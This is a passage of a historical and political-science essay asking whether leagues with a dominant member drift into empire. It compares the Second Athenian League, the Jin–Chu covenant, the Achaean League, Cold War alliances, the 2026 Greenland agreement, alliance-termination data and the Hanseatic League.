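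The decree also has no provision for a member to leave. Baron (2006), in *The Aristoteles Decree and the Expansion of the Second Athenian League*, argues that an erased name on the side of the stone was that of the Parians, who already appeared on the front, and that the mason was correcting his mistake. Many scholars had thought that the name belonged to Jason, the ruler of Pherae in Thessaly, and that the Athenians removed it when he left the league.

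### Did Athens keep its word?

Athens needed money for the fleet, and within about five years it was collecting payments from the allies, which it called *syntaxeis*, or contributions. The historian Theopompus wrote that an Athenian politician chose the word because the Greeks hated the old word, tribute. But the payments were also much smaller than the tribute had been, and the allied council seems to have had a part in setting them. Athenian orators mention totals of 45 and 60 talents a year for the middle of the century, when the league had shrunk, compared with about 600 in 431 BC.

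The league lost its purpose in 371, when Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra. Thebes stopped taking part and drew several other members away, and in 369 Athens allied with Sparta, the enemy named in the league's charter. Athens kept the league going and used its fleet for its own aims, especially recovering the northern city of Amphipolis. In 365 it captured Samos from a Persian garrison, and Athenian settlers took over the island. More settlers went to Potidaea in 361. After a revolt on the island of Ceos, Athens made some of the islanders' lawsuits subject to appeal in Athens.

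The historian Jack Cargill gave the best-known defence of Athens in a 1981 book and in *Hegemony, not empire. The Second Athenian League* (1982). In Cargill's view, the Athenians largely kept their promises to members. Samos and Potidaea do not appear among the members on the stone, so the settlements there did not break the ban on holding allied land. The contributions were a shared cost of war, and Ceos had rebelled. Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, goes further and finds no evidence that Athens ever imposed a system of government on an ally.

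Hamilton (1980), in *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism*, took a less favourable view and wrote that the founding of the league soon led to a revival of Athenian imperialism. Some cases support this. Inscriptions from the 350s mention an Athenian garrison on Andros and an Athenian governor on Amorgos, and both islands are on Attic Inscriptions Online's list of members. Athens could argue that it was protecting them in wartime, but the charter made no exception for war. According to Diodorus, the Athenian general Chares went to Corcyra, another ally, in about 361 and stirred up a violent civil conflict, though he may have acted without orders.

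Cargill's case is fairly strong if the question is only whether Athens obeyed the text of the decree. Compared with the first league, the breaches were few and mostly late. But the allies still had reason to worry about Samos, where Athenians had driven Greeks off their land and settled on it, a few miles from several members. This was legal only because Samos was not on the decree's inscribed list of members.

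In 357 BC Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium revolted against Athens, with support from Mausolus, who governed Caria in south-western Asia Minor for the Persians. Historians call this the Social War, a name they also use for the later revolt of Rome's allies. Athens attacked Chios with 60 ships and lost. The next year the rebels had 100 ships at sea, and Athens had 120 after sending reinforcements. Athens lost again at Embata, and when the Persian king threatened to enter the war, it made peace in 355 and let the rebels leave the alliance.

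Chios had helped Athens against Samos in 440, but it now fought against Athens alongside Rhodes and Byzantium. The rebels got out of the league with their own fleets and the support of Mausolus on the mainland, and without any help from its charter. But Mausolus soon installed a garrison and a friendly oligarchy on Rhodes, and within a few years the Rhodian democrats were asking Athens for help.

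The league survived in a reduced form until Philip defeated Athens in 338. *The Second Athenian League* (2016), a thesis from Brandeis University, notes that many members had defected even before the Social War, and blames stagnant institutions. The charter fits that description. It was written for a war against Sparta and made almost impossible to amend, so the league had no agreed purpose once Sparta was weak.

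### Jin, Chu and the covenant of 546 BC

Two centuries earlier, Chinese statesmen tried another solution, with two leaders who could check each other. In the sixth century BC the Zhou kings ruled northern China only in name, and the larger states under them made their own wars and alliances. Jin led a group of northern states. Chu, a kingdom in the middle Yangtze region, led another and wanted the smaller states between it and Jin, such as Zheng, Song, Chen and Cai.

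States in this period confirmed agreements by killing an animal, smearing its blood on their lips and swearing an oath. *The League of the North* (Brooks, 2010) counts 104 such covenants in the official chronicle of the state of Lu, sixteen of them described with a special term for swearing together. Jin used these joint covenants to hold its allies together against Chu. Jin also tried making peace with Chu. In 579 their envoys met in Song and swore to stop fighting, but Chu attacked Zheng a few years later, and in 575 the two powers fought a major battle.

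Xiang Xu, a minister of Song, arranged the second attempt. He was friendly with the chief ministers of both powers and persuaded each that refusing would look bad. One Jin minister argued that war was a disaster for small states, and that if Jin refused a plan to end it, Chu would accept and win over Jin's allies. The fullest account is in the *Zuo zhuan*, a narrative history probably compiled in the fourth century BC. Its compilers cannot have known the speeches word for word.

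Chu proposed the main term, which was that states following Jin would now pay court to Chu as well, and Chu's followers would pay court to Jin. The two leaders exempted Qi and Qin because Jin could not give orders to Qi, nor Chu to Qin. Two very small states, Zhu and Teng, stayed out of the covenant because Qi and Song, respectively, claimed them as dependents. The agreement did not limit armies or appoint anyone to judge whether a state had broken it.

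The ceremony nearly went wrong because Chu's men wore armour under their clothes and both sides wanted to smear the blood first, which was the leader's privilege. Jin gave way. Chinese Text Project's *Zhao Gong*, the *Zuo zhuan*'s chapter on Duke Zhao of Lu, shows that this still rankled in 541, when the states met at Guo to renew the covenant. A Jin officer warned his chief minister, Zhao Wu, that Chu had got the better of Jin last time and might do so again. An old commentary in Chinese Text Project's *Volume 6* explains that he meant Chu had smeared the blood first. Zhao Wu answered that he would keep faith as a farmer keeps weeding, because a good harvest comes in the end even if some years are bad. Chu proposed simply reading out the old text over the sacrificial animal, and Jin agreed.

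Lu violated the pact while the delegates were still meeting at Guo, attacking its small neighbour Ju and taking the town of Yun. Ju complained, and Chu wanted to execute Lu's envoy. Zhao Wu talked Chu out of it, arguing that every state had lost land at its borders at some time and that a leader should attend to great matters and overlook small ones. The envoy went home, and that autumn Lu's troops marked out the boundaries of the captured land. Zhao Wu may have saved the peace, but Ju had appealed to both guarantors and neither recovered the town.

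The pact required the small states to visit two courts and bring gifts to both. In the winter of 545 the rulers of Lu, Song, Zheng and others set out for Chu, whose king died before they arrived. The Duke of Lu went on, and his hosts made him help prepare the body for burial. He did not get home until the following summer. At Guo the envoy of Song said that large states give orders and small ones obey, and that he knew only how to obey. In 529 Zichan, the chief minister of Zheng, argued with Jin's officials from noon until dusk before they agreed to reduce what his state owed.

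Before 546 BC, a state such as Zheng could at least change sides if the leader of its league demanded too much. Afterward it owed tribute to both Jin and Chu, and neither had much reason to protect it from the other. But changing sides had repeatedly led one or the other to send an army against Zheng, so paying both may well have been better for it.

Soon after Guo, the prince who had led Chu's delegation there killed the king, his nephew, and took the throne. He then tested the limits by annexing Chen in 534 and Cai in 531. Jin called a meeting about Cai and sent an envoy to ask Chu to spare it, but Chu refused and Jin did nothing more. Both states regained their independence in 529 after a coup in Chu, probably more because the new king needed friends than because of anything Jin did.

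Even so, Jin and Chu fought no major war against each other for about forty years. In 506 Cai asked Jin to lead an attack on Chu. Jin assembled the armies of many states, but one of its ministers demanded a bribe, Cai would not pay it, and the campaign came to nothing. Cai then turned to Wu, a rising kingdom near the mouth of the Yangtze, which ended the peace by capturing Chu's capital that same year. Jin's great families were soon fighting one another and eventually divided the state among themselves.

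Modern historians mostly count the experiment as a failure. In the abstract of a talk published by the University of Cambridge (2026), the historian Yuri Pines says that attempts in this period at order under one, two or several leading powers all failed and ended in a war of all against all. Asian Review of Books' *“China’s Aristocratic Age” by Yuri Pines*, a review of his book, explains that the system was stable only while the leading states followed vague traditions of self-restraint, because promises could not hold back a power set on expansion. That fits Chen and Cai. But "failure" is a harsh judgement on the covenant's main purpose, since forty years is a long peace between two such rivals, and the balance between them seems to have kept it. The balance did nothing to stop Wu, which had grown strong outside the arrangement.

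### The Achaean League

The Achaean League came closest to removing the problem of a dominant member. Four small cities in the northern Peloponnese, Dyme, Patrai, Pharai and Tritaia, refounded an older federation around 281 BC. Sicyon, a larger city outside the region, joined in 251, and within sixty years the league covered the whole Peloponnese. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Achaean League*, each city's main duty was to supply a quota of soldiers to the common army, and each sent one to three representatives to league meetings, depending on its size. Livius' *Achaean League* explains that people were citizens of the league as well as of their own city, so they could move to another member city and become citizens there fairly easily.

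In the passage known as *Eulogy of the Achaean League* (c. 150 BC), Polybius writes that the league's members had the same laws, weights, measures and coinage, and a common council and courts. He thought the Peloponnese fell short of being a single city only because no single wall surrounded it. The members had therefore given up more of their independence than the early allies of Athens had, but they gave it to common institutions that no one city controlled.

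Ancient Origins' *The Achaean League’s Struggle and Beginnings of Federalism* quotes Polybius, who credits the league's success to its first members, who reserved no privileges for themselves and admitted newcomers on equal terms. From 255 BC the league had a single general, elected each year, who could not serve two years running. Aratus of Sicyon, its leading politician, held the post roughly every other year for three decades. An ambitious man could get further by winning a league election than by making his own city supreme. Lydiadas, the tyrant of Megalopolis, gave up his power in 235 BC and brought his city into the league, and the Achaeans soon elected him general.

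Polybius was hardly impartial, since he came from Megalopolis, his father had been general, and he had commanded the league's cavalry himself. He admits that the Achaeans forced some cities to join, but says that those cities soon accepted it. Sparta did not accept it after the Achaeans brought it in against the wishes of many Spartans in 192 BC. Four years later the Achaeans pulled down Sparta's walls and abolished its traditional laws. A league without a dominant member could still treat an unwilling member much as Athens had treated Thasos.

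The other weakness was military. In the 220s Sparta was winning a war against the league, and Aratus asked the king of Macedon for help. In return, the king demanded the fortress above Corinth, which Aratus had captured from Macedon twenty years before. The Achaeans later changed sides and joined Rome, which broke Macedon's power in 197, but this only replaced one strong patron with another. In 167 the Romans, doubting the league's loyalty, deported about a thousand leading Achaeans to Italy, including Polybius. When Sparta tried to leave and the Achaeans went to war to stop it, Rome intervened. In 146 a Roman army defeated the league and destroyed Corinth.

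The Achaean League lasted about 135 years without any member coming to rule the others. This was largely because new members joined as equals, the general changed every year, and Corinth, Argos, Megalopolis and Sicyon were all substantial cities. These conditions did not give the league an army that could stand up to Macedon or Rome.

### Restraint or weakness?

| Question | Peloponnesian League, to 404 BC | Second Athenian League | Covenant of 546 BC | Achaean League |
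|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the means of force? | Each city has its own infantry; Sparta commands | Athens has the largest fleet; several allies have their own | Jin and Chu, fairly equally | Cities send quotas to a common army |
| Who sets contributions and judges disputes? | Spartan officers set troop numbers; the congress votes on war | Athens and the allied council; some appeals go to Athens | The two leaders | Common council and courts |
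| Do the rules bind the leader? | Yes, on starting a league war | Mostly, for members named on the stone | Hardly; Chu annexes Chen and Cai | Yes; the general changes every year |
| Can a member leave? | Not legally; Elis stays out for twenty years | Thebes does, and four allies win a war to do so; Ceos fails | Not safely | No; the league fights Sparta to prevent it |
| Is there a rival to turn to? | Argos and Athens | Thebes, later Mausolus and Macedon | None strong enough until Wu | Macedon, later Rome |

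A sceptic could explain much of this by the leaders' weakness. Sparta had too few citizens to govern the Peloponnese directly. Athens was far poorer in the fourth century than in the fifth, and the orator Demosthenes recalled a time when its yearly revenue was no more than 130 talents. Neither Jin nor Chu could defeat the other for good. On this view, the votes, charters and covenants reflected an existing balance of power and would have failed as soon as one side became strong enough to ignore them.

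Sparta's behaviour after 404 BC and Chu's treatment of Cai support the sceptic's doubts about whether rules make a difference. The Achaean League is a better example of rules that did. Greek cities usually competed for leadership over one another, but the league's largest cities could compete for an office instead.

Written promises may also help allies that still have their own forces. Gradual demands are hard to resist because no single one seems worth a war, but a ban on garrisons makes the first garrison an obvious breach. The revolt of 357 is only weak evidence that the charter worked this way, because the rebels, according to Demosthenes, accused Athens of plotting against them. This suggests they worried more about what Athens might do next than about any clause it had already broken.

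## The case for a dominant member

The Achaean League had no dominant member, and it came to depend first on Macedon and then on Rome. This fits the view of some economists and political scientists that a league needs one member strong enough to pay for what everybody needs and to punish cheating. Weaker members may sensibly prefer such a leader to a league of equals that cannot protect them.

### Why somebody has to pay

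The best-known version of the argument came from the economist Charles Kindleberger. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), he asked why a recession had turned into a ten-year slump across much of the world, and concluded that the world economy needs one country to keep it stable. That country has to keep its market open when others cannot sell their goods, keep lending abroad in bad times, and lend in a panic when nobody else will. Britain had done this before 1914, but by 1929 it was too weak, and the United States was unwilling. Other countries protected themselves, mostly at one another's expense.

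Political scientists developed this argument for a dominant member into hegemonic stability theory, in which "hegemony" means a large lead in power. Its logic resembles Olson and Zeckhauser's. If a warship costs 10, a leader that values it at 12 will build it, but if five equal members each value it at 4, none will build it alone. Punishing cheats raises the same difficulty, because whoever sends ships against a defaulter bears the cost while every honest member benefits. Under this theory, a leader should do what Athens did when it insisted on collecting arrears from its allies.

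Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) gave a less flattering picture of the leader. In Gilpin's account, a dominant state provides security and protects property in return for revenue, much as a government does. It also writes rules that suit itself. Other states go along partly because they gain and partly because they remember that the dominant state won the last great war. Gilpin did not expect such an order to last, since the cost of maintaining it rises while rivals catch up.

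Duncan Snidal's 1985 article, *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory*, pointed out that the theory overlooks how a small group of members may be able to do the leader's job together. In the example of the five equals, three could share the cost of the warship at 3⅓ each and still come out ahead, even if the other two paid nothing. If one of the three dropped out, the remaining two would have to pay 5 each and would give up, so each has a reason to stay in. Jin and Chu kept the peace between themselves for about forty years, which also suggests that one leader is not always necessary. The theory's main modern cases are Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States after 1945 and the period between them, which is very little to generalise from. The theory is more convincing as an account of why leagues of many small members have trouble acting than as proof that only a single leader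 can help them.

### Leaders that restrain themselves

Fearon's work on bargaining suggests that a growing leader cannot credibly promise to behave well. G. John Ikenberry offered a partial answer in *After Victory* (2001), a study of what the winners did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that comes out of a war far ahead of the rest can dominate them, withdraw, or strike a bargain. It then accepts rules and joint institutions that limit how it uses its power, and the weaker states agree to follow it. The leader gives up some immediate gains, but it spends less on coercion and may keep a favourable order after its lead has shrunk. The weaker states get some protection against being bullied or abandoned.

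Ikenberry thought democracies were better at this, because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their officials and see a change of policy coming. Athens is an awkward case for that claim, because it debated its policy towards its allies in public and Mytilene still feared it. Elections can also bring in a government that dislikes the bargain its predecessors made.

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad put more weight on the wishes of the weaker side. His 1986 article *Empire by Invitation?* argued that western European governments asked for American money and protection after the Second World War, often before Washington was ready to give them. Lake (2001), in *Beyond Anarchy*, describes events that fit this argument. The United States rejected British proposals for a regional security arrangement as late as January 1948. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February, and within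 a month the American Secretary of State had accepted the idea. Most of what Lundestad called an empire was hegemony by Doyle's definition, because the western Europeans still governed themselves.

An invitation to lead is little guide to what happens afterwards. Thucydides has Athenian envoys tell the Spartans in 432 BC that Athens had merely accepted an empire when others offered it, and that honour, fear and self-interest had then kept it from giving the empire up.

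Lake, a political scientist, argues that a leading state decides how much control to take over other states by weighing what it gains from cooperating, what it would lose if a partner broke its word, and what it would have to spend or give up to establish control. The resulting security arrangements range from ordinary alliances, through protectorates that give up their foreign policy, to outright empires. The leader can gain control by compensating its partners, limiting its own freedom to exploit them, or using force.

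The Soviet Union illustrates the third method. It wanted to defend itself along an unbroken line as far west as possible, so any country in eastern Europe could have opened a gap or demanded large concessions for staying in the alliance. Controlling these countries removed that danger, and control was easy to impose because the Soviet army had already occupied the region while defeating Germany. Moscow then installed governments with little support at home. Lake argues that their unpopularity helped the Soviet Union, because they needed Moscow's backing to stay in office. By the estimates he cites, Moscow took nearly $1 billion a year out of the region until 1956, but by the 1980s it was paying about $17 billion a year in subsidies.

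Lake's theory explains why a leader might choose a loose alliance in one place and an empire in another, but "bargain" is a strained word for an arrangement that can be efficient for the leader and miserable for everyone else. The theory usefully predicts that a leader will want the firmest control where an ally has something irreplaceable, such as a port or a forward base. Athens kept officials at the Hellespont, on the route of its grain ships, for much the same reason.

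### Did the allies want Athenian rule?

In a 1954 article that Low reprints, the historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix argued that Thucydides' own reports disprove his repeated claim that the allies hated Athens. Thucydides writes in general terms of whole cities longing to be free, but in the revolts he describes in detail, the leaders are usually a few rich men, and most of the citizens are loyal to Athens or at least unenthusiastic about leaving.

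At Mytilene in 427 BC, the Spartan commander gave the common people heavy armour to attack the besieging Athenians. They turned on their own rulers instead, and the city had to surrender. When the Spartan general Brasidas reached Acanthus in 424, the people let him in partly because he threatened their harvest. A small group betrayed Torone to him, to the dismay of most of its citizens. At Mende the common people attacked the Spartan-led garrison once an Athenian army arrived. De Ste. Croix found no visible pro-Athenian party only at Ephesus and perhaps Miletus.

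Some allies stayed loyal even when this was clearly dangerous. In Sicily in 413 BC, when an Athenian force was about to surrender, the Syracusans offered freedom to any allied islanders in it who changed sides. The contingents of only a few cities accepted.

De Ste. Croix's explanation was that poor citizens in the allied cities feared their own rich more than they feared Athens. Athenian power kept democracies in office, and Athenian juries gave ordinary people somewhere to take a complaint against a local oligarch. Phrynichus, an Athenian who was about to join an oligarchic coup, supported this view in 411 when he warned that an oligarchy at Athens would not win the allies over. He said they saw the Athenian people as their refuge, and the Athenian upper classes as the men who proposed the measures that harmed the allies and gained most from them. He had no obvious reason to invent something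 so damaging to his own side.

Jacqueline de Romilly replied in 1966 that nobody can infer public opinion from the behaviour of small cities caught between large fleets. In the civil war at Corcyra, the oligarchs' fortunes changed as 12 Athenian ships arrived, then 53 Peloponnesian ones, then 60 more from Athens. Both parties at Megara waited to see who would win. Allies tended to revolt when Athens looked weak, after the plague or the disaster in Sicily, and to keep quiet when it looked strong. De Romilly accepted that every city may have had a party that liked Athens, but said nobody could now tell how large it was. Violence also changed which citizens remained in a city. Samos stayed loyal after 412, but its democrats had just killed about 200 of their richer opponents and exiled 400 more.

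Low also objects that Athens was not always committed to democracy abroad, and that some historians think Greek civil wars were mostly fought between rival groups of the rich. Low adds that de Ste. Croix trusted Thucydides' facts while rejecting his judgements, even though Thucydides chose which facts to report. At Mytilene, for instance, Thucydides says that the people were demanding a share of the grain, so hunger may explain the mutiny just as well as affection for Athens.

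De Romilly's argument also weakens the evidence for hatred, because if cities' behaviour under pressure reveals nothing about their feelings, the revolts of 412 are no better a guide than their earlier obedience. She preferred to rely on Thucydides' own statements, which means putting a great deal of trust in one exiled general. The islanders in Sicily are the hardest case for her, because Athens could no longer do much to them, though they may have doubted the Syracusans' promise. De Ste. Croix probably showed that many people in the allied cities preferred Athens to the likely alternative, which is weaker than his claim that most of them welcomed its rule.

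Finley asked who gained from the Athenian empire and who paid for it, and left aside the debate over its popularity. The clearest winners were poor Athenians, who received land overseas, regular grain and wages. A standing fleet of 100 triremes needed 20,000 men. Some were foreigners and not every ship was at sea, but thousands of Athenians earned money by rowing each year. The empire also helped to pay citizens for holding public office. Finley concluded that it benefited the poorer half of the Athenians to an extent unknown in the Roman empire or in modern ones. He found it harder to say what rich Athenians got, apart from estates abroad and a large navy without higher taxes.

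How the empire affected its allies is much less certain. No source records how the cities raised their tribute, but Greek cities normally taxed the rich, so Finley inferred that the rich bore the burden. If he was right, a poor man in an allied city could get Athenian protection at little direct cost, which would help explain the loyalty de Ste. Croix found.

Archaeology has not settled the matter. John Cook noticed in 1961 that the Greek cities of Ionia, on the coast of Asia Minor, had left few buildings from the fifth century, and he blamed the tribute they paid to Athens. Robin Osborne, also in Low's collection, answered that archaeologists had barely excavated many of the sites. The cities with colossal temples had built them in the sixth century and may have seen no need for more.

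### France, Hungary and Czechoslovakia

The Cold War provides a clearer test of consent, because members of both alliances tried to loosen their ties. In March 1966 President de Gaulle told the United States that France would leave the military command of NATO, which the United States and its western allies had founded in 1949. He also told the allies to remove their bases from France, which they did by the following spring, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Belgium. The Americans resented the decision but did not punish France for it. France remained a party to the treaty and rejoined the command in 2009.

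Hungary's government announced on 1 November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Soviet troops attacked Budapest three days later, and a Hungarian court eventually had the prime minister, Imre Nagy, hanged. In 1968 Czechoslovakia's communist leaders relaxed censorship, but they did not try to leave the pact and kept promising to be loyal allies. The Soviet Union invaded that August with contingents from Poland, Bulgaria and Hungary. These three countries helped put down a fellow member, as Chios and Lesbos had helped Athens against Samos.

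The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet Union. France left the command but stayed in the alliance, had its own nuclear weapons, and was not on the front line. West Germany would have been a harder test. Albania left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 and was not invaded, probably because it shared no border with any other member and had China's support.

The United States was also less restrained in some places than in others. In 1956 it used Britain's need for financial help to force an end to the Anglo-French attack on Egypt. It had long interfered in the domestic politics of Central America, and Lake classes its earlier role there as an informal empire.

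Even so, the difference in Europe was very large, and it affected how the two leaders' rivals responded. After the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948, new spending authority for American defence rose from a planned $9.8 billion to $13.9 billion. Lake argues that Soviet control over eastern Europe provoked a stronger reaction than NATO did, so ruling allies may hurt a leader more than it appears to. When Moscow stopped supporting the eastern governments in 1989, they fell within months, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. NATO survived and admitted most of the Pact's former members at their request.

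### The dispute over Greenland

In 2007 Nexon and Wright judged that the United States was, overall, less of an imperial power than it had been during the Cold War. President Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland makes that judgement less secure. About 56,000 people live on the island, which governs itself within the kingdom of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. It also has an American base used for missile warning, so it is the kind of irreplaceable site that, under Lake's theory, a leader would want to control.

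ABC News' *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026) quotes Trump's promise that "one way or the other, we're going to have Greenland." In January 2026 the White House said military force was among the options under discussion, according to Rasmussen and Jacobsen's *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump* (2026). The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American takeover would end the alliance. She also pointed out that a 1951 defence agreement already gave the United States wide access to the island (Fortune, 2026).

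Denmark and Greenland refused to bargain over sovereignty. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale*, Trump then turned to NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and quickly reached an understanding with him, though Rutte had little or no power over the matter. Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) reports that at Davos that month Trump withdrew his threats to punish Denmark and other European countries that opposed him.

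The pressure then moved to the terms on which American forces could use the island. Under the existing rules, the United States had to consult and inform Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its military operations there. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Washington wanted to remove all limits on its military presence.

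The three governments signed a new agreement on 22 September. The text, published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It allows the United States to expand its existing base, to establish defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and to add others later. The parties are to settle "implementation details" for these later areas by mutual agreement. If they have not agreed within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The article on defence areas does not specify what happens if the ministers disagree, or state plainly that Denmark and Greenland may refuse, so a future dispute could easily centre on these gaps.

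The agreement has no end date, according to Großwald's *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment* (2026), and would still apply if Greenland became independent. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Naleraq, the opposition party most closely associated with independence, complained that Greenland had gained nothing economically. AFP's *Denmark's parliament ratifies security agreement with US, Greenland* reports that all 109 members present in Denmark's 179-seat parliament voted in favour.

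In *Trump's push to acquire Greenland almost broke NATO*, Keyton (2026) doubted that the United States had gained enough to justify the distrust it caused, since it could probably have got the same terms by asking politely. He thought Greenland might be the real winner, because it had taken part in a binding agreement as a country for the first time. At the signing, Trump did not answer when reporters asked whether he had now ruled out acquiring the island.

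European governments had doubts about American protection before this. At a campaign rally in February 2024, Trump said he would encourage Russia to do whatever it wanted to allies that did not pay enough. On his way to NATO's summit in June 2025, he said his commitment to the mutual defence clause depended on how one defined it. At that summit, the allies agreed to aim to spend 3.5 per cent of national income on core defence and another 1.5 per cent on related items by 2035.

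American pressure has therefore pushed the allies to rebuild their own forces, whereas the allies of Athens let theirs decline once they paid money instead of supplying ships. If America's allies carry this through, and do not merely buy American weapons that need American support, the United States will be less able to dictate to them. Greenland has also been looking for other partners. It signed a declaration on relations with the European Union two weeks before the defence agreement (Council of the European Union, *Joint Declaration by the European Union*, 2026).

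### Consent that is hard to withdraw

The main objection to Lundestad and Ikenberry is that an ally's consent can become almost impossible to withdraw. A state that accepts protection can let its own forces decline, while its politicians build careers on the leader's friendship and its army comes to rely on the leader's equipment. Twenty years later it may still consent, but mainly because it depends too heavily on the leader to refuse. Outsiders then have de Romilly's problem, since obedient allies look much the same whether they are content or afraid. The Greenland agreement raises a related difficulty, because a parliament voted for it within a year of hearing threats against the island, and the agreement would bind an independent state that does not yet exist.

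Defenders of a dominant member can reply that every useful promise limits somebody's later freedom. An ally that could leave during a crisis would give the others little security, and in Ikenberry's account the leader accepts limits too. Members that break away may also end up worse off. Many cities that escaped Athens after 404 BC got Spartan governors and paid tribute to Sparta. Rhodes fought its way out of the second Athenian league and then received a garrison from Mausolus.

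This is a good reason to join a league with a strong leader, but a weaker reason to trust that one can leave later. France could defy the United States in 1966 partly because it had kept its own army and built its own nuclear weapons. Denmark could refuse to give up Greenland partly because other European countries supported it.

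## How often leagues end in empire

Much of the argument about unequal leagues depends on Athens, so it matters whether its case was typical. No one seems to have made a full count of how leagues ended. The closest substitutes are studies of how often one power came to dominate a whole system of states, and records of how modern alliances ended.

### One power over a whole system

Coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler from dominating Europe. Many political scientists have thought that domination by one state is unusual, because other states combine in this way against any that grows too strong. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, believed this had held in every period, though the evidence came mostly from modern Europe.

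*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested the idea on other parts of the world. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), has eight case studies covering seven systems, with two studies on the rise of Rome. In most of these systems, one power came to dominate. Assyria did so in the Middle East by the seventh century BC, the Maurya kings ruled most of India in the third, and Qin had conquered the other Chinese states by 221 BC. Rome took over the Mediterranean, Tenochtitlan took over much of Mexico, and China was far stronger than its neighbours in early modern East Asia. The clearest exception is Persia's failure to conquer mainland Greece.

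Kaufman and colleagues treated states as one system if each had to take the others' behaviour into account. They classed a system as hierarchic if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. Rome qualified even though the Parthian empire and many German tribes remained independent. They used Doyle's definition of hegemony, so their count of dominant powers includes some that fell well short of empire.

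They counted an alliance as balancing only if it was meant to check a state that might dominate the whole system. Such alliances failed or never formed for several reasons. Distant states were tempted to free ride on those at the frontier. States also found it hard to know which state was the real danger, as the Achaeans learned after helping Rome against Macedon. Copying the strongest state's army or tax system might have helped, but such reforms often threatened powerful people at home. A conqueror could also bribe its opponents or make separate deals with them, as Qin did with members of the coalitions against it.

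Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that domination was likely if the rising power governed conquered land well enough to gain strength from it and no new power entered from outside the system. Europe did not meet the second condition, because Russia and later the United States joined its wars. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and agreed that a balance is not the normal condition of international politics.

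These studies are better at refuting Waltz than at measuring how common domination is. Wohlforth and colleagues argued that their choice of cases didn't matter, because a single significant counterexample disproves a universal theory. That is correct, but it also means that six systems out of seven shouldn't be read as a rate. The book also draws on a larger database and counts the decades that systems spent under different distributions of power, which gives most weight to whatever lasted longest. A system that was divided for 300 years and then ruled by an empire for 300 would count as half balanced, even though its balance had collapsed completely.

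Dominating a system of states is also different from turning a league into an empire. Rome did both, while Qin conquered its rivals without first leading them in an alliance. Athens turned its league into an empire but never dominated the whole Greek world, because Sparta and Persia remained outside its control.

Even if every system eventually fell to one power, most leagues would not end as the Delian League did. Suppose a system contains twenty leagues, and the leader of one conquers everyone. The other nineteen fall to an outsider, whatever their own leaders did to them earlier. So if one power often comes to dominate a system, outsiders will often conquer leagues, but this doesn't show how often leaders subdue their own allies.

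### How modern alliances end

The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project records the terms of military alliances that states signed between 1815 and 2018, so it leaves out every ancient and medieval league. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) uses an earlier version of the data to follow 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed from 1816 to 1989, until the end of 2001.

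| What happened to the alliance | Number |
|---|---|
| A member broke a major term or withdrew early | 105 |
| The members replaced it with different military obligations | 75 |
| It ran to its agreed end | 47 |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 |
| It was still in force, or a new treaty continued the same obligations | 44 |

The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average. Three in ten, or 92, were replaced peacefully. The members renegotiated 75 of these, and the other 17, all from the last group, gave way to new treaties with the same main obligations. But the stronger partner may still have dictated a renegotiation that both governments accepted.

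The table has no line for alliances in which one partner took over the other. Leeds and Savun counted an alliance as ending through loss of independence only when the ally was not responsible for that loss. They recorded Germany's 1938 annexation of Austria as a loss of independence that ended Austria's alliance with Hungary and Italy, but as a German violation of the alliance between Germany and Austria. The 105 violations therefore include takeovers by an ally along with ordinary broken promises. Such takeovers make up at most about a third of the sample, and probably far less.

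The coders may not have counted quieter forms of control as endings. They relied first on what governments said, and treated an alliance as continuing if its members confirmed that it was, even after an apparent violation. A government installed by the stronger ally, like Hungary's after 1956, would probably confirm it.

The study also left out alliances of three or more states, because their members may leave at different times. This excludes the cases most like the Delian League, in which the allies' difficulty in acting together helped the leader. Leeds and Savun did find, however, that an alliance was more likely to end early if a member had become much stronger or weaker since signing the treaty. Modern states often responded to such a shift by breaking or rewriting the treaty, which Naxos could not do.

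### The Hanseatic League

Some leagues fade away, as the Hanseatic League did. It grew out of associations of German merchants and towns in the late twelfth century and eventually took in nearly 200 settlements, from Estonia to the Netherlands. It protected its members' trade and won them privileges in foreign ports. Its leading city was Lübeck, where the first general assembly, or Diet, met in 1356.

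In 1367 a group of Hanseatic towns allied with several Dutch ones against King Valdemar IV of Denmark and paid for the war with a toll on their own shipping. The peace of 1370 gave them castles on the coast of Scania, in what is now southern Sweden, for fifteen years. They handed the castles back in 1385, when the term expired, and let the wartime alliance lapse, whereas Athens had kept collecting tribute after its war with Persia ended.

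Lübeck never had the means to rule the other towns. The Hansa had no permanent common fleet or treasury, and towns equipped ships for each war. The Diet's decisions took effect only if the town councils carried them out, and many towns sent no delegates. The Hansa did not appoint a permanent official until 1556. When Lübeck tried to decide who would be king of Denmark in the 1530s, most of the other towns stayed out of the war, and Lübeck lost.

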